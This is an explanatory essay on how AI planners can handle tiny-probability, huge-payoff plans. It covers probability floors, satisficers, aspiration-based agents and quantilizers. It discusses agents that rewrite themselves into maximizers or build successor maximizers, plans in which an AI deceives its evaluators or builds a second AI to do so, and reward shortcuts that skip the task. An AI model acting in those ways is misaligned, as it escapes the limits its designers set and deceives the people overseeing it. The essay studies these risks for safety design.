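The blog post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* defends a kind of floor. A commenter objects with the example of an unhealthy diet that adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. An agent that considers the diseases one by one ignores them all, but if the risks are independent, the eater has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The commenter also proposes an "Inverse Lottery" for 10,000 people, in which the organiser pays everyone a dollar except one person chosen at random, who has to pay $20,000. Anyone with a floor above one in 10,000 would take part, and the organiser would make about $10,000 a round.

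Tail discounting handles the diet, because the agent looks at the chance of any result at least as bad as a disease, but it doesn't handle a single lottery ticket. Kosonen reports that Nicholas Smith and Monton answer a similar objection by saying that an agent should judge relevantly similar choices together. An agent that expects to play 10,000 rounds would then face a 63% chance of having to pay at least once, and would decline.

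This reply is less convincing when the choices belong to different agents. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for the Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are a million systems and each has a 1 in 200,000 chance. If all of them fire, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one will succeed. But an operator with a floor of 1 in 100,000 sees no point in firing, and if every operator reasons this way, no system fires and the asteroid hits the Earth.

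The operators could ask what they can achieve as a group. Each would then fire because the others exist, even if the others are far away and beyond that operator's influence. The operator of a lone system with the same chance of success would do nothing. It seems strange that the number of distant colleagues should matter so much when the operator's own shot is the same.

### Where to put the floor

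Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, put the floor at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37. Monton's floor is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row. Kosonen, who reports all three figures, adds that Monton lets people choose their own floors within reason. Choosing one's own floor seems acceptable for private gambles, but less so for judging which of two plans would do more good.

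Each long shot in the running example has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, so an agent using Buffon's or Condorcet's floor would ignore it, but an agent using Monton's would not.

No floor excludes all the objectionable long shots and nothing else. Beckstead and Thomas point out that an agent with a floor of 0.00001 and no limit on utility still prefers a 0.000011 chance of a large enough payoff to any finite payoff it could have for certain. They suggest that a vague threshold might soften the problem, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable, but an agent that runs on a computer needs a definite rule. Another commenter on the blog post realised that reducing the weight of small probabilities gradually wouldn't remove the abrupt change in the agent's preferences. A large enough payoff outweighs everything else at any weight above zero, so the change moves to the point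 where the weight reaches zero.

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* derives a floor from the number of chances an agent will get. Expected value is a good guide to repeatable bets because the results tend to average out. Someone who accepted one offer a second for 60 years would accept about 1.9 billion of them. If each had a 10<sup>−21</sup> chance of winning, the probability of never winning would be 0.999999999998. The post therefore proposes ignoring any chance so small that the agent would expect less than one success in a lifetime, but acknowledges that this is too strict, because it would mean not wearing a seat belt. It also leaves open whether the relevant lifetime is one person's or the whole species'. The same question arises for software, since a program that runs in a million copies gets a million times as many chances.

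Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to fix the probability of a very unlikely outcome, and that rounding the probability down to zero can then be justified. This applies to the agent in the running example, whose estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten or more. But coarse evidence could equally justify rounding up. Ord and colleagues raised a one-in-a-billion risk to one in a million because the argument for the lower figure might be flawed. The agent therefore needs some further reason to think that zero is the better guess.

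Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, doubts that improbability is the right test for which outcomes to ignore. In one example, a warlord offers to release medicine for millions of children in exchange for pocket change, provided it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week. Even if snow were no more likely than the mugger's magic, Kaczmarek would accept the warlord's offer and walk away from the mugger. Snow in Los Angeles is consistent with what we know about the world, while magic would force us to rethink it. On this view, agents may ignore *outlandish* outcomes, which can happen only under models of the world that together receive a tiny share of the agent's belief.

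The distinction is attractive, but it applies the floor to models instead of outcomes, and someone must still decide how small a share counts as tiny. It also doesn't rule out any long shot that depends on ordinary luck.

### Paying for what one already has

An agent that ignores small probabilities values a gamble differently when it is part of a larger one. Kosonen considers this objection especially hard to answer, and it applies to tail and stochastic discounting as well as the simpler versions. Suppose the floor is 2%, and the agent would rather have nothing than toss a coin to win $1 or lose $1 million. Now suppose two larger gambles each pay $1 in 98% of cases. In the other 2%, the first gives the agent nothing and the second makes it toss the coin. The chance of losing $1 million in the second gamble is only 1%, so an agent that uses stochastic discounting ignores it. The agent compares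 a 98% chance of $1 in the first gamble with a 99% chance in the second, and prefers the second.

A trader can profit from this:

1. The agent starts with the larger gamble that includes the coin toss.
2. The trader offers to replace it with the same gamble minus half a cent in every outcome. If the agent refuses and the 2% case occurs, the trader will offer to cancel the coin toss.
3. The agent foresees that it would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore amounts to holding the gamble without the coin toss, which it values at 98 cents.
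4. It values the trader's replacement at about 98.5 cents, so it accepts.

Whatever happens next, the agent has half a cent less than if it had refused both offers.

The agent could escape by planning to refuse both offers and sticking to the plan. But if the 2% case occurred, it would have to risk $1 million on a coin toss when it could walk away for free. Kosonen considers sticking to the plan untenable, especially since the loss could be of any size. The stronger reply is that fanatics have the same kind of problem. Kosonen cites work by Russell and Isaacs showing that other series of trades can exploit any agent with unbounded utilities, whether or not it ignores small probabilities. The objection therefore supports bounding utility more than it supports accepting long shots.

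### The case for accepting long shots

Beckstead and Thomas argue that the difficulties are not peculiar to floors. Their result, which came up earlier in connection with bounded utility, is that every theory for ranking gambles must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. The argument has four steps:

1. Start with a payoff that is certain, such as one more year of happy life.
2. Lower its probability slightly and offer a larger payoff in return. Unless the theory is timid, some larger payoff makes the new gamble better.
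3. Repeat this. A finite number of slight reductions can take the probability from 1 down to any level above zero.
4. If each gamble is better than the one before and the theory is transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain payoff. The theory is therefore reckless.

A slight reduction is enough to cross the floor, because a probability just above it and one just below it are close by any standard. This is true even if earlier reductions got closer and closer to the floor without crossing it. An agent with a floor refuses the trade that crosses it and is therefore timid.

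An agent that ignores chances below a fixed floor still accepts nearly all long shots above it. Each trade in the earlier series offers ten times the years of life at a 0.1% lower chance. With a floor of one in 100,000 and no limit on utility, the agent accepts 11,507 of these trades in a row before refusing one. This leaves it with a 1 in 100,000 chance of living for 10<sup>11,507</sup> years, and it will almost certainly die soon.

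*Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends discounting against this argument by also applying it to changes in probability. The post assumes that each trade lowers the probability by less than the threshold, and it accepts ordinary expected-value reasoning for larger changes. In this example, however, roughly the first 4,600 trades each lower the probability by more than one in 100,000. Ordinary reasoning would therefore take the agent from a certain year of life to a 1% chance of survival before the discounting of small changes began.

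Ignoring chances below the floor can also look worse than timid. In another case adapted from Beckstead and Thomas, a rescue has a chance just over one in 100,000 of saving 1,000 people. A new method would save 10,000 in 99 out of 100 successful rescues and 999 in the other one. The chance of saving 10,000 is now slightly below the floor, so an agent that uses stochastic discounting counts every success as saving only 999 and keeps the old method. It gives up 9,000 extra lives in nearly every success to avoid losing one life in the rest.

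Wilkinson defends fanaticism partly by showing, as Kosonen reports, that anyone who rejects it must give up one of two principles. Under *stochastic dominance*, one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. Under *separability*, the ranking of an agent's options should not depend on distant matters that the agent cannot affect. The asteroid operators who take account of one another violate separability.

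Russell's assessment weakens this argument. In their general forms, the two principles contradict each other, so fanatics have to give one up too. "This looks like very bad news for Separability", Russell wrote in a 2021 paper that Kosonen quotes. Kosonen replies that the contradiction appears only when the distant outcomes are correlated with the nearby ones. A floor leads to violations even when the two sets of outcomes are independent, which may be harder to excuse.

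Beckstead and Thomas think reckless agents have problems too. A reckless agent values a ticket for the St. Petersburg game above any prize the game could yield, so it would always swap its winnings for a new ticket. It also prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality. This need not make every long shot compulsory, because rational agents may be free to differ in how much weight they give to small chances, as long as they avoid the extremes. A designer who held this more permissive view could give an agent a floor without making it irrational, but would still need a practical reason to prefer that agent to a more fanatical one. In response to Beckstead and Thomas, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) goes further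 and suggests putting decision theory aside when the values are huge. A person can do that, but a program that ranks thousands of plans needs some rule for the extreme cases, even if the rule is to ask a person.

### What a search does to a floor

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the probabilities. In practice it has to apply the floor to its own estimates, and a search tends to find the estimates that are wrong.

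In the running example, a long shot passes a floor of one in 100,000 only if the agent overestimates its one-in-a-billion chance by a factor of at least 10,000. That is an error of at least four standard deviations, which happens about once in 32,000 estimates. With 10,000 long shots, there is a 27% chance that at least one passes. The agent then values it at 10,000 units or more and chooses it, although it is worth 1 unit. With a million long shots, about 32 pass, and the agent is practically certain to choose wrongly.

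| Floor | Chance of a wrong choice with 1,000 long shots | With 10,000 | With 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 0.03% | 0.3% | 25% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 27% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 6% | 46% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

The floor still improves the agent's choices in a search of moderate size, since without it the agent with 10,000 long shots would almost always choose wrongly. But to set the floor, a designer has to know roughly how many plans the agent will consider and how large its errors are. A floor that works in testing may fail when the same agent gets a faster computer and can consider more plans.

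Correcting the estimates first helps. In the version of the example where the long shots differ as much as the agent's errors do, about 23 of the 10,000 raw estimates exceed one in 100,000. After shrinkage, the best-looking long shot typically has a chance of about two in a million, so the floor excludes it, and the chance that any plan passes is only 0.6%. With a million long shots, that chance rises to 47%. However, a plan that passes after correction probably does have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and the agent will carry it out.

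A wider search finds more of these plans. Suppose the first candidate has a one-in-ten chance of yielding 1,000 units, and each further candidate is ten times less likely to succeed but yields a hundred times as much if it does. Each has ten times the expected utility of the one before, so the agent chooses the least likely plan that the floor allows. With a floor of one in 100,000, that plan yields 100 billion units if it succeeds, but it fails 99,999 times in 100,000. The earlier planner that ignored remote possibilities had the same problem, because possibilities just above its cut-off dominated its totals.

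The agent can also combine plans if it can attempt many of the original long shots one after another. A plan of 9,000 attempts has a nine-in-a-million chance of at least one success, so the agent values it at zero. A plan of 11,000 attempts has a chance just above the floor, so the agent values it at about 11,000 units. An agent that decides on each attempt separately would make none of them, while one that searches over long sequences of actions would find the combination.

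The most dangerous effect is that the agent ignores small chances of large losses. Kaczmarek notes that agents who ignore small probabilities will accept an arbitrarily large risk for an arbitrarily small reward. Suppose a plan yields 91 units but has a 1 in 200,000 chance of losing a billion. Its expected utility is about −4,900, yet an agent with a floor of 1 in 100,000 prefers it to the ordinary plan's certain 90. A search for the highest return will favour plans like this, because the agent doesn't count risks below the floor.

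Estimation errors make this problem worse. Suppose a plan yields 100 units but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a billion, and the agent's estimates have the usual error. The agent has a 2.3% chance of underestimating the risk by a factor of more than 100 and therefore ignoring it. If it considers 100 such plans, there is a 90% chance that at least one will look perfectly safe. An agent without a floor would prefer such a plan to the ordinary one only if it underestimated the risk by a factor of about 100,000, which happens about three times in 10 million.

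A designer could apply the floor only to gains, so that the agent still counts every chance of loss, however small. The agent would then turn down Bostrom's mugger, who promises extra happy days of life. But it would still pay the mugger in Yudkowsky's original story, who threatens to kill more people than anyone could count.

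## An agent that stops at a good enough plan

An agent with a probability floor ignores some outcomes but still looks for the plan with the highest total. It could instead stop looking once it finds a good enough plan. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". A satisficer sets an *aspiration level* and looks for a plan that reaches it. According to *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), Simon proposed in 1955 that the level rises when acceptable options have been easy to find and falls when they have been hard to find.

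An agent with a modest aspiration level may still choose a long shot, even though it doesn't need one. If it needs only 80 units, an ordinary plan that yields 90 for certain is enough. But a plan with a tiny chance of a billion is also acceptable if the agent values it at more than 80, so the agent needs some way to choose between the two.

### Which acceptable plan to take

There are at least three ways to design a satisficer:

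- The agent takes the first acceptable plan it finds. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives this as the standard definition.
- The agent searches the whole list and picks an acceptable plan at random.
- The agent aims at a target range and rejects plans that score above it as well as plans that score below it.

In the running example, each of the 10,000 long shots is worth 1 unit, so the agent has to overestimate one at least 80-fold to accept it. The chance of this is 2.85% for each long shot, so about 285 of them pass, as does the one ordinary plan.

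| Rule | Long shots that pass | Chance of taking the ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|
| Random plan valued at 80 or more | 285 | 0.35% |
| First plan valued at 80 or more, in random order | 285 | 0.35% |
| First plan valued at 80 or more, ordinary plan first | 285 | 100% |
| Random plan valued between 80 and 95 | 45 | 2% |
| Any plan with an estimated 95% chance of at least 80 units | practically none | practically 100% |

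Taking the first acceptable plan therefore helps only if the agent generates ordinary plans early. If ten long shots come before the ordinary plan, the agent has a 75% chance of reaching the ordinary plan without accepting any of them. The chance falls to 50% with 24 long shots and 6% with 100. A person would probably think of the ordinary plan first, but a program that generates action sequences at random would not.

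Adjusting the threshold does not solve the problem. At 50 units, about 450 long shots pass. Raising the threshold to 100 still lets about 230 through and excludes the ordinary plan. An agent that followed Simon's account could easily end up at the higher threshold, because it would find acceptable plans everywhere and raise its aspirations.

Langendorf and Burgess (2025), in *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life*, prove that in a search with limited time, the best threshold is finite and higher than the average reward on offer. Their searcher decides whether to keep a reward it is already getting, while a planner has only estimates. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a program that also learns from results. It scores each action by multiplying the action's share of past trials by how far its results are above or below the aspiration level. When every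 action falls short, rarely tried ones score best, so the program explores until an action reaches the level, then sticks with it. Such a program would soon give up on a long shot, which almost always yields nothing, even if the long shot really had a high expected utility.

Better estimates would not make the random choice safe either. In the variant where each long shot yields 100 billion units if it succeeds, its true expected utility is 100, so all 10,000 would correctly pass a threshold of 80. An agent aiming for 80 to 95 would reject them only because their expected utility is too high, and it would accept a long shot with an expected utility of 90.

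### The satisficer's curse

Selecting by a threshold also favours overestimates. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) defines this curse as the systematic overvaluation that occurs when someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimated value exceeds a positive threshold. Marks regards it as more general than the winner's curse, which requires rival bidders in an auction, and the optimizer's curse, which requires choosing the highest estimate. The satisficer's curse can affect someone who considers only one project.

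Suppose the true values of projects are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in their estimates are normal with the same standard deviation. A client accepts any project with an estimate above 1. The accepted projects have an average estimate of 1.83 but an average true value of 0.92, which is below the threshold.

This disappointment does not grow as the search gets longer. In the running example, the long shots that pass a threshold of 80 have a median estimated value of about 155 units and a mean of about 330, whether the agent considers 100 candidates or 10,000. A maximizer's overestimate rises to about 7,000 units over the same list. The satisficer overestimates its chosen plan by less, but that plan is still worth only 1 unit.

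Shrinkage corrects the satisficer's overestimates as it does the maximizer's. But if the long shots' true values vary as much as the agent's errors do, about 300 long shots are still acceptable, and on average they are worth what the agent now estimates. So an agent that picks an acceptable plan at random will still almost always take a long shot.

### A threshold on the chance of success

A satisficer can avoid this by setting its threshold on something other than expected utility. A commenter under *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, compares two agents that each want nine paperclips. The first accepts any plan whose expected number of paperclips is at least nine, so it would accept a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, where the expected number is ten. The second counts at most nine paperclips in any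 outcome before taking the average. It values the same gamble at 9 × 10<sup>−100</sup> paperclips, so it would rather make nine. In the running example, counting at most 80 units in any outcome would reduce the estimate for the best-looking long shot from 7,000 units to about 0.0006.

A simpler rule is to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of yielding 80 units. A long shot would pass only if its estimate were off by about nine standard deviations, which is practically impossible among 10,000 random estimates. The rule also excludes long shots that really are worth 100 units, so it deals with both causes of the problem. However, it excludes research with a 50% chance of a cure just as it excludes the mugger. It also places no limit on what happens in the remaining 5% of cases, so a plan with a 5% chance of disaster would pass.

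The agent should not try to make the chance of success as high as possible. Another commenter points out that an agent that does this is maximizing a different utility function, one that equals 1 when it reaches the target and 0 otherwise. Armstrong's *Anti-Pascaline satisficer* (2015) describes how such an agent could build the ten paperclips it wants, then two more to be sure, then twenty more, then install cameras to count them and robots to guard the cameras. It can never quite rule out that it dreamed the whole thing, so it always has some doubt left to reduce.

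Armstrong suggests applying a probability floor to that doubt. If the agent treats a tiny chance of failure as zero, it has no reason to go on. A fixed 95% threshold has the same effect. Armstrong adds that the agent might still build more paperclips, because the rule only removes the pressure to do so.

A limited goal also doesn't ensure that the agent does the intended job. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) examines agents that are rewarded for relieving an internal need, such as hunger. Their total reward is bounded because an agent cannot relieve more need than it started with. But if one of its actions resets the need directly, the agent can get the full reward without doing the task. The bound limits how much reward this shortcut can give, but the shortcut may still be the easiest way to relieve the need.

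### Whether a satisficer becomes a maximizer

Armstrong's 2011 post argues that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer. His satisficer has a target for expected utility and can rewrite its own program. Writing *U* for utility:

E[*U* | an agent maximizes *U*] ≥ E[*U* | an agent satisfices for *U*]

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So if a satisficer has a complicated strategy that would reach its target, it could also rewrite itself as a maximizer and then carry out the strategy. If the rewriting is easy, this may be the simplest acceptable plan. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers find a very good way to forbid them from becoming maximizers.

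Commenters objected that a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no reason to change. Armstrong's argument shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to such an agent, not that the agent prefers it. BruceyB, another commenter, supplied a case in which the agent does need to change:

1. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips.
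2. If she wins, the host offers her nine. If she refuses those, she gets ten.
3. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because they meet her target. Her expected total is therefore 8.5, which is too low.
4. A maximizer would wait for the ten and expect nine in total. Sally can meet her target by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

Sally has this difficulty because she judges one decision at a time. If she could choose a whole strategy in advance and keep to it, she would plan to refuse the nine paperclips and would not need to rewrite herself. If several strategies met her target, she could still use her original tie-breaking rule to choose between them. A satisficer that caps its payoffs has a further reason not to change, since a maximizer without the cap would gamble away the nine paperclips.

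Armstrong's inequality also assumes that the maximizer's estimates are right. In the running example, a satisficer that understood its own errors would see that a maximizer would choose a long shot worth 1 unit, far below the target. A satisficer that trusted its estimates would expect about 7,000 units from becoming a maximizer and find the change acceptable. Even a satisficer that never rewrites itself might build a separate maximizer to do its work, as several commenters warned, and that maximizer might keep going after the satisficer would have stopped.

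In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong describes an agent that would usually avoid becoming a maximizer. It tries to keep its expected utility between two limits, and a maximizer might exceed the upper one. Suppose the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receive whichever it chooses. If it aims for an average of about 1/2, it can choose at random. If it aims for 2/3, it has to take the larger number every time, as a maximizer would. For a target in between, it could take the larger number when both exceed 1/2 and otherwise choose at random, which gives an average of 25/48. (The post gives 19/48, but that is less than the average from choosing at random.) Armstrong calls the agent odd and not directly useful, and claims only that it doesn't *immediately* want to become a maximizer.

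### Why a random acceptable plan may be dangerous

Turner had a different objection to satisficing. Suppose an AI picks at random among plans with a very high score, and it can earn such a score by deceiving its evaluators itself or by building a second AI to deceive them. If building the second AI takes fewer steps, far more plans of a given length will use that method than direct deception, because it leaves more steps that can be anything.

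If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, for instance, 10<sup>5</sup> plans begin with a particular 15-step deception, and 10<sup>10</sup> begin with a particular 10-step method of building the second AI. A random choice among all these plans would pick one that builds the second AI about 99,999 times in 100,000. Limiting the score to between 0 and 1 might let some good plans reach the maximum, but Turner expected many bad ones to reach it too.

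Turner's argument is strongest when the threshold is so high that honest plans rarely pass. If five ordinary steps were enough, 10<sup>15</sup> plans would begin with those steps, and they would far outnumber the elaborate deceptions. This favours modest goals, as does the theorem by Kwa and colleagues on accepting anything above a high score, because when errors are heavy-tailed, nearly everything that passes a high threshold does so because of an error in its score. Turner's argument also counts all sequences of actions equally, so sampling from the plans a trusted person might make would change the odds.

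### Passing a target from step to step

The most developed satisficing agents come from SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Their designers give them a range of acceptable results, called an *aspiration*, instead of a quantity to maximize. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), an aspiration can cover several measures at once, as when an agent is asked to buy ten apples or oranges in total at no more than one euro each. The agent has to bring the expected totals into the acceptable range.

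*Aspiration-based designs 2* (2024), a post from the same project, describes the simplest case, in which the expected value of one quantity must equal a target. Suppose the target is 90, and the agent knows the lowest and highest expected totals it could get after each action.

1. The agent picks a candidate action by any method. If it could then expect between 100 and 160, it takes the nearest reachable value, 100, as the target for that action.
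2. This is too high, so it picks a second action that errs the other way. If it could then expect between 20 and 70, the target for that action is 70.
3. It chooses the first action with a probability of two-thirds and the second with a probability of one-third, so that the average is 90.
4. It acts, observes the result and sets a new target for the situation it has reached.

In the last step, the agent sets the new target at the same relative position within the range that is now possible. Suppose an action offers expected totals between 50 and 150. It leads with equal probability to a lucky situation, with totals between 100 and 200, or an unlucky one, with totals between 0 and 100. A target of 90 is 40% of the way up the original range, so the agent aims for 140 if it is lucky and 40 if it is not, which average to the original 90.

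Every step preserves the average, and the agent never sets itself a target it cannot reach. Dima and colleagues use this to prove that the expected totals always end up in the acceptable range if that range was reachable at the start. The proof assumes that the agent has a correct model of a finite world and never returns to an earlier situation. The computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, so the method stays practical for larger problems than a search through whole plans does.

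With several measures, the agent also needs a set of reference policies whose results surround the target. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find these policies. In their tests on randomly generated decision trees, with two actions and two possible results at each step, the work appeared to grow in proportion to the number of measures. Dima and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that an agent with one measure can learn its reference policies by trial and error. These experiments test whether the method can be computed, not how the agent would behave with a faulty model or a misleading measure.

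### What an aspiration leaves open

A target for the average does not rule out long shots. The agent in the running example could meet a target of 90 by choosing the long shot it values at 7,000 about 1.3% of the time and otherwise doing something worthless. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that make the total less variable. This would separate the plans clearly, because the total has a standard deviation of about 300,000 for a long shot that the agent values at 90 units and zero for the ordinary plan.

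The designers can also state the aspiration as probabilities of events, such as at least a 95% chance of 80 units and at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious loss. The first condition excludes the long shots, and the second covers disasters that a threshold on success does not rule out. The agent still has to estimate both probabilities. With the errors of the running example, about 16% of the time it would estimate a 1 in 1,000 risk as 1 in 10,000 or lower, and so accept it.

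Many policies meet an aspiration, so the agent can consider safety when choosing among them. Dima and colleagues propose favouring actions that resemble a trusted default policy, or that leave the agent less able to cause disorder in its surroundings if it malfunctions. They would make safer actions more likely but keep some randomness, because minimizing these risks outright would bring back the extreme optimization they want to avoid. They argue that a randomly chosen adequate action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way, which is hard to reconcile with Turner's view. Who is right depends on how common dangerous plans are among the acceptable ones.

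An agent whose aspiration range runs from some minimum up to the best possible result starts out as an ordinary satisficer. As the agent shifts and narrows this range, the upper end often falls below the best result still available, so the agent avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

### From targets to soft maximization

Heitzig's later paper with Ram Potham, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), replaces the target with a quantity that the agent tries to increase. That quantity is people's power to reach a wide range of possible goals, and the agent doesn't need to know which goals they actually have. To guard against over-optimization, it chooses better actions more often than worse ones but doesn't always choose the best one.

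To measure one person's power, the agent takes the probability that the person could reach each possible goal, raises it to an exponent greater than 1, and adds up the results. If the exponent is 2, one goal that the person is certain to be able to reach counts as 1, while a thousand goals with a one in a thousand chance each count as only 0.001 in total. The agent therefore prefers reliable options to a collection of remote ones. Its reward is always negative and approaches zero as everyone gains power, so no single success can be worth an enormous amount.

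*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar measure from a list of desirable properties. One property is that adding an all-powerful person should not change the total, which keeps the agent from concentrating power in a few people. The paper examines stylized situations and leaves tests to a companion paper.

Soft maximization alone would not stop the agent from choosing long shots in the running example. If the agent chose each plan with a probability proportional to its value estimate, it would choose the ordinary plan only about once in 1,600 tries, because the 10,000 long shots have a combined estimate of about 140,000 units. Favouring high estimates more strongly would make it choose the most overestimated plans more often. Heitzig and Potham's design protects against long shots mainly by limiting the reward and giving little weight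 to unlikely goals.

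## An agent that samples from the better plans: the quantilizer

A satisficer that picks at random among all acceptable plans may easily pick a dangerous one. A *quantilizer* instead draws from plans that a trusted source, such as a person, might make, and favours the better ones only to a limited degree. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed the idea in a 2015 paper for AAAI's 2016 workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*.

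### How a quantilizer chooses

The designer supplies a *base distribution*, which gives each plan the probability that the trusted source would choose it, and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. The agent then works as follows:

1. It ranks the plans by its value estimates, best first.
2. It goes down the ranking, adding up the plans' base probabilities, until the total reaches *q*.
3. It picks one of these plans at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

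If adding a plan would take the total past *q*, the agent counts only the part of that plan's probability that fits. With *q* = 0.1, the agent chooses from the best tenth of what the trusted source would do. With *q* = 1 it imitates the source, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the plans the source might make. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer based on human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

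The "best tenth" is a tenth of the probability, not of the number of plans. Slightly different versions of a dangerous plan share the small probability that a person would do anything of the kind. Having a thousand versions therefore doesn't make the plan a thousand times likelier to be chosen, whereas it could with a satisficer that picks at random.

### A limit on hidden costs

Let *D*(*a*) be the base probability of plan *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. For plans above the cut-off, *Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q*. For the plan at the cut-off, *Q*(*a*) is at most *D*(*a*)/*q*, and for plans below it, *Q*(*a*) is zero. So the quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times as likely to choose any given plan as the base distribution is.

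Suppose each plan also has a hidden cost *c*(*a*), a harm that the agent's value estimate leaves out. MIRI's example is an agent that has to win money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. If the hidden cost is never negative, then:

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*D*(*a*)/*q*) *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × average cost under the base distribution

With *q* = 0.1, the expected hidden harm is at most ten times what it would be if the agent imitated the trusted source. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is or which plans cause it. If one in a million of a human trader's plans would cause a crash, at most one in 100,000 of the quantilizer's plans would.

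Taylor also proved that no strategy has a higher estimated value than the quantilizer among those that keep the expected cost within 1/*q* times the base level for *every* non-negative cost. If a strategy made some plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, the expected cost would exceed this bound if that plan carried all of the hidden cost. A strategy with the guarantee therefore can't raise any plan's probability by more than a factor of 1/*q*. A quantilizer gets the most estimated value within that limit by giving the best plan as much probability as allowed, then the next best, until no probability is left.

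The same argument explains why the agent has to choose at random. Suppose it always took the plan at the 95th percentile instead of the top-ranked one. If a person would choose that plan once in a million times, the agent would still make it a million times more likely.

A limit on the ratio for each plan is much stricter than a KL penalty, which allows a rare extreme action. But the limit doesn't guarantee good plans. With heavy-tailed errors, a very small *q* can fail in the same way as a very high threshold for accepting plans.

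MIRI also suggests that a quantilizer may be less likely than a satisficer to build a maximizer to do its work. If people would hardly ever build one, a quantilizer will rarely build one either.

### Two base distributions for the running example

The agent again has an ordinary plan worth 90 units and 10,000 long shots worth 1 unit each, some of which it greatly overrates. Suppose a person would choose the ordinary plan 99% of the time and a random long shot the other 1%. With *q* = 0.1, the theorem limits the agent's chance of choosing a long shot to 10 × 1% = 10%.

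The actual chance is far lower. Only about 2.5% of the long shots look better than the ordinary plan, and together they have a base probability of 0.025%. They rank first, and the ordinary plan fills the rest of the best tenth. The agent therefore takes a long shot 0.25% of the time, less often than the person would, because most long shots look bad and fall outside the best tenth.

| *q* | Limit on the chance of a long shot | Actual chance |
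|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 2.5% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 100% |

The middle column also gives the actual chance in the variant where each long shot pays 100 billion and is truly worth 100 units. An agent with perfect estimates would rank all the long shots above the ordinary plan, so with *q* = 0.1 it would take one 10% of the time. The quantilizer thus limits long shots whether they rank highly because of an error or because they are worth more, while shrinkage does not limit them in both cases.

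The length of the list no longer matters much. If the person's 1% were spread over a million long shots instead of 10,000, the best-looking one would have a higher estimate, but the agent would still take a long shot only 0.25% of the time.

Now suppose all 10,001 plans are equally likely under the base distribution. The best tenth then contains about 1,000 plans, only one of which is the ordinary plan, so the agent takes a long shot 99.9% of the time. About three-quarters of the time, it picks a long shot that it rates *below* the ordinary plan and that really is worse.

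The agent, its estimates and *q* are the same in both cases, so the protection comes from the base distribution. Giving every plan equal probability means trusting a strange scheme as much as an ordinary one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) examines quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, among other decision-makers, for a tendency to seek power.

A designer might also leave out the very top of the ranking. In the first case, all the overrated long shots lie within the top 0.1% of the base probability, so an agent that skipped that 0.1% and drew from the next 10% would always take the ordinary plan. The theorem does not give a better guarantee for skipping the top, because it assumes nothing about where hidden costs lie. In other problems, the agent would discard its best plans.

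### How small to make *q*

A smaller *q* gives the agent better plans by its own estimates but weakens the limit on hidden costs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small numerical example, intended to show how training a language model can go wrong, that also illustrates this choice. A model can give three answers:

| Answer | Base probability | Score | True acceptability |
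|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Second | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Third | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

Among the two common answers, the better one also scores higher, so the score seems informative. But the rare third answer has the highest score and is the least acceptable. A maximizer would always give it. A quantilizer's results depend on *q*:

| *q* | Chance of the third answer | Average acceptability |
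|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
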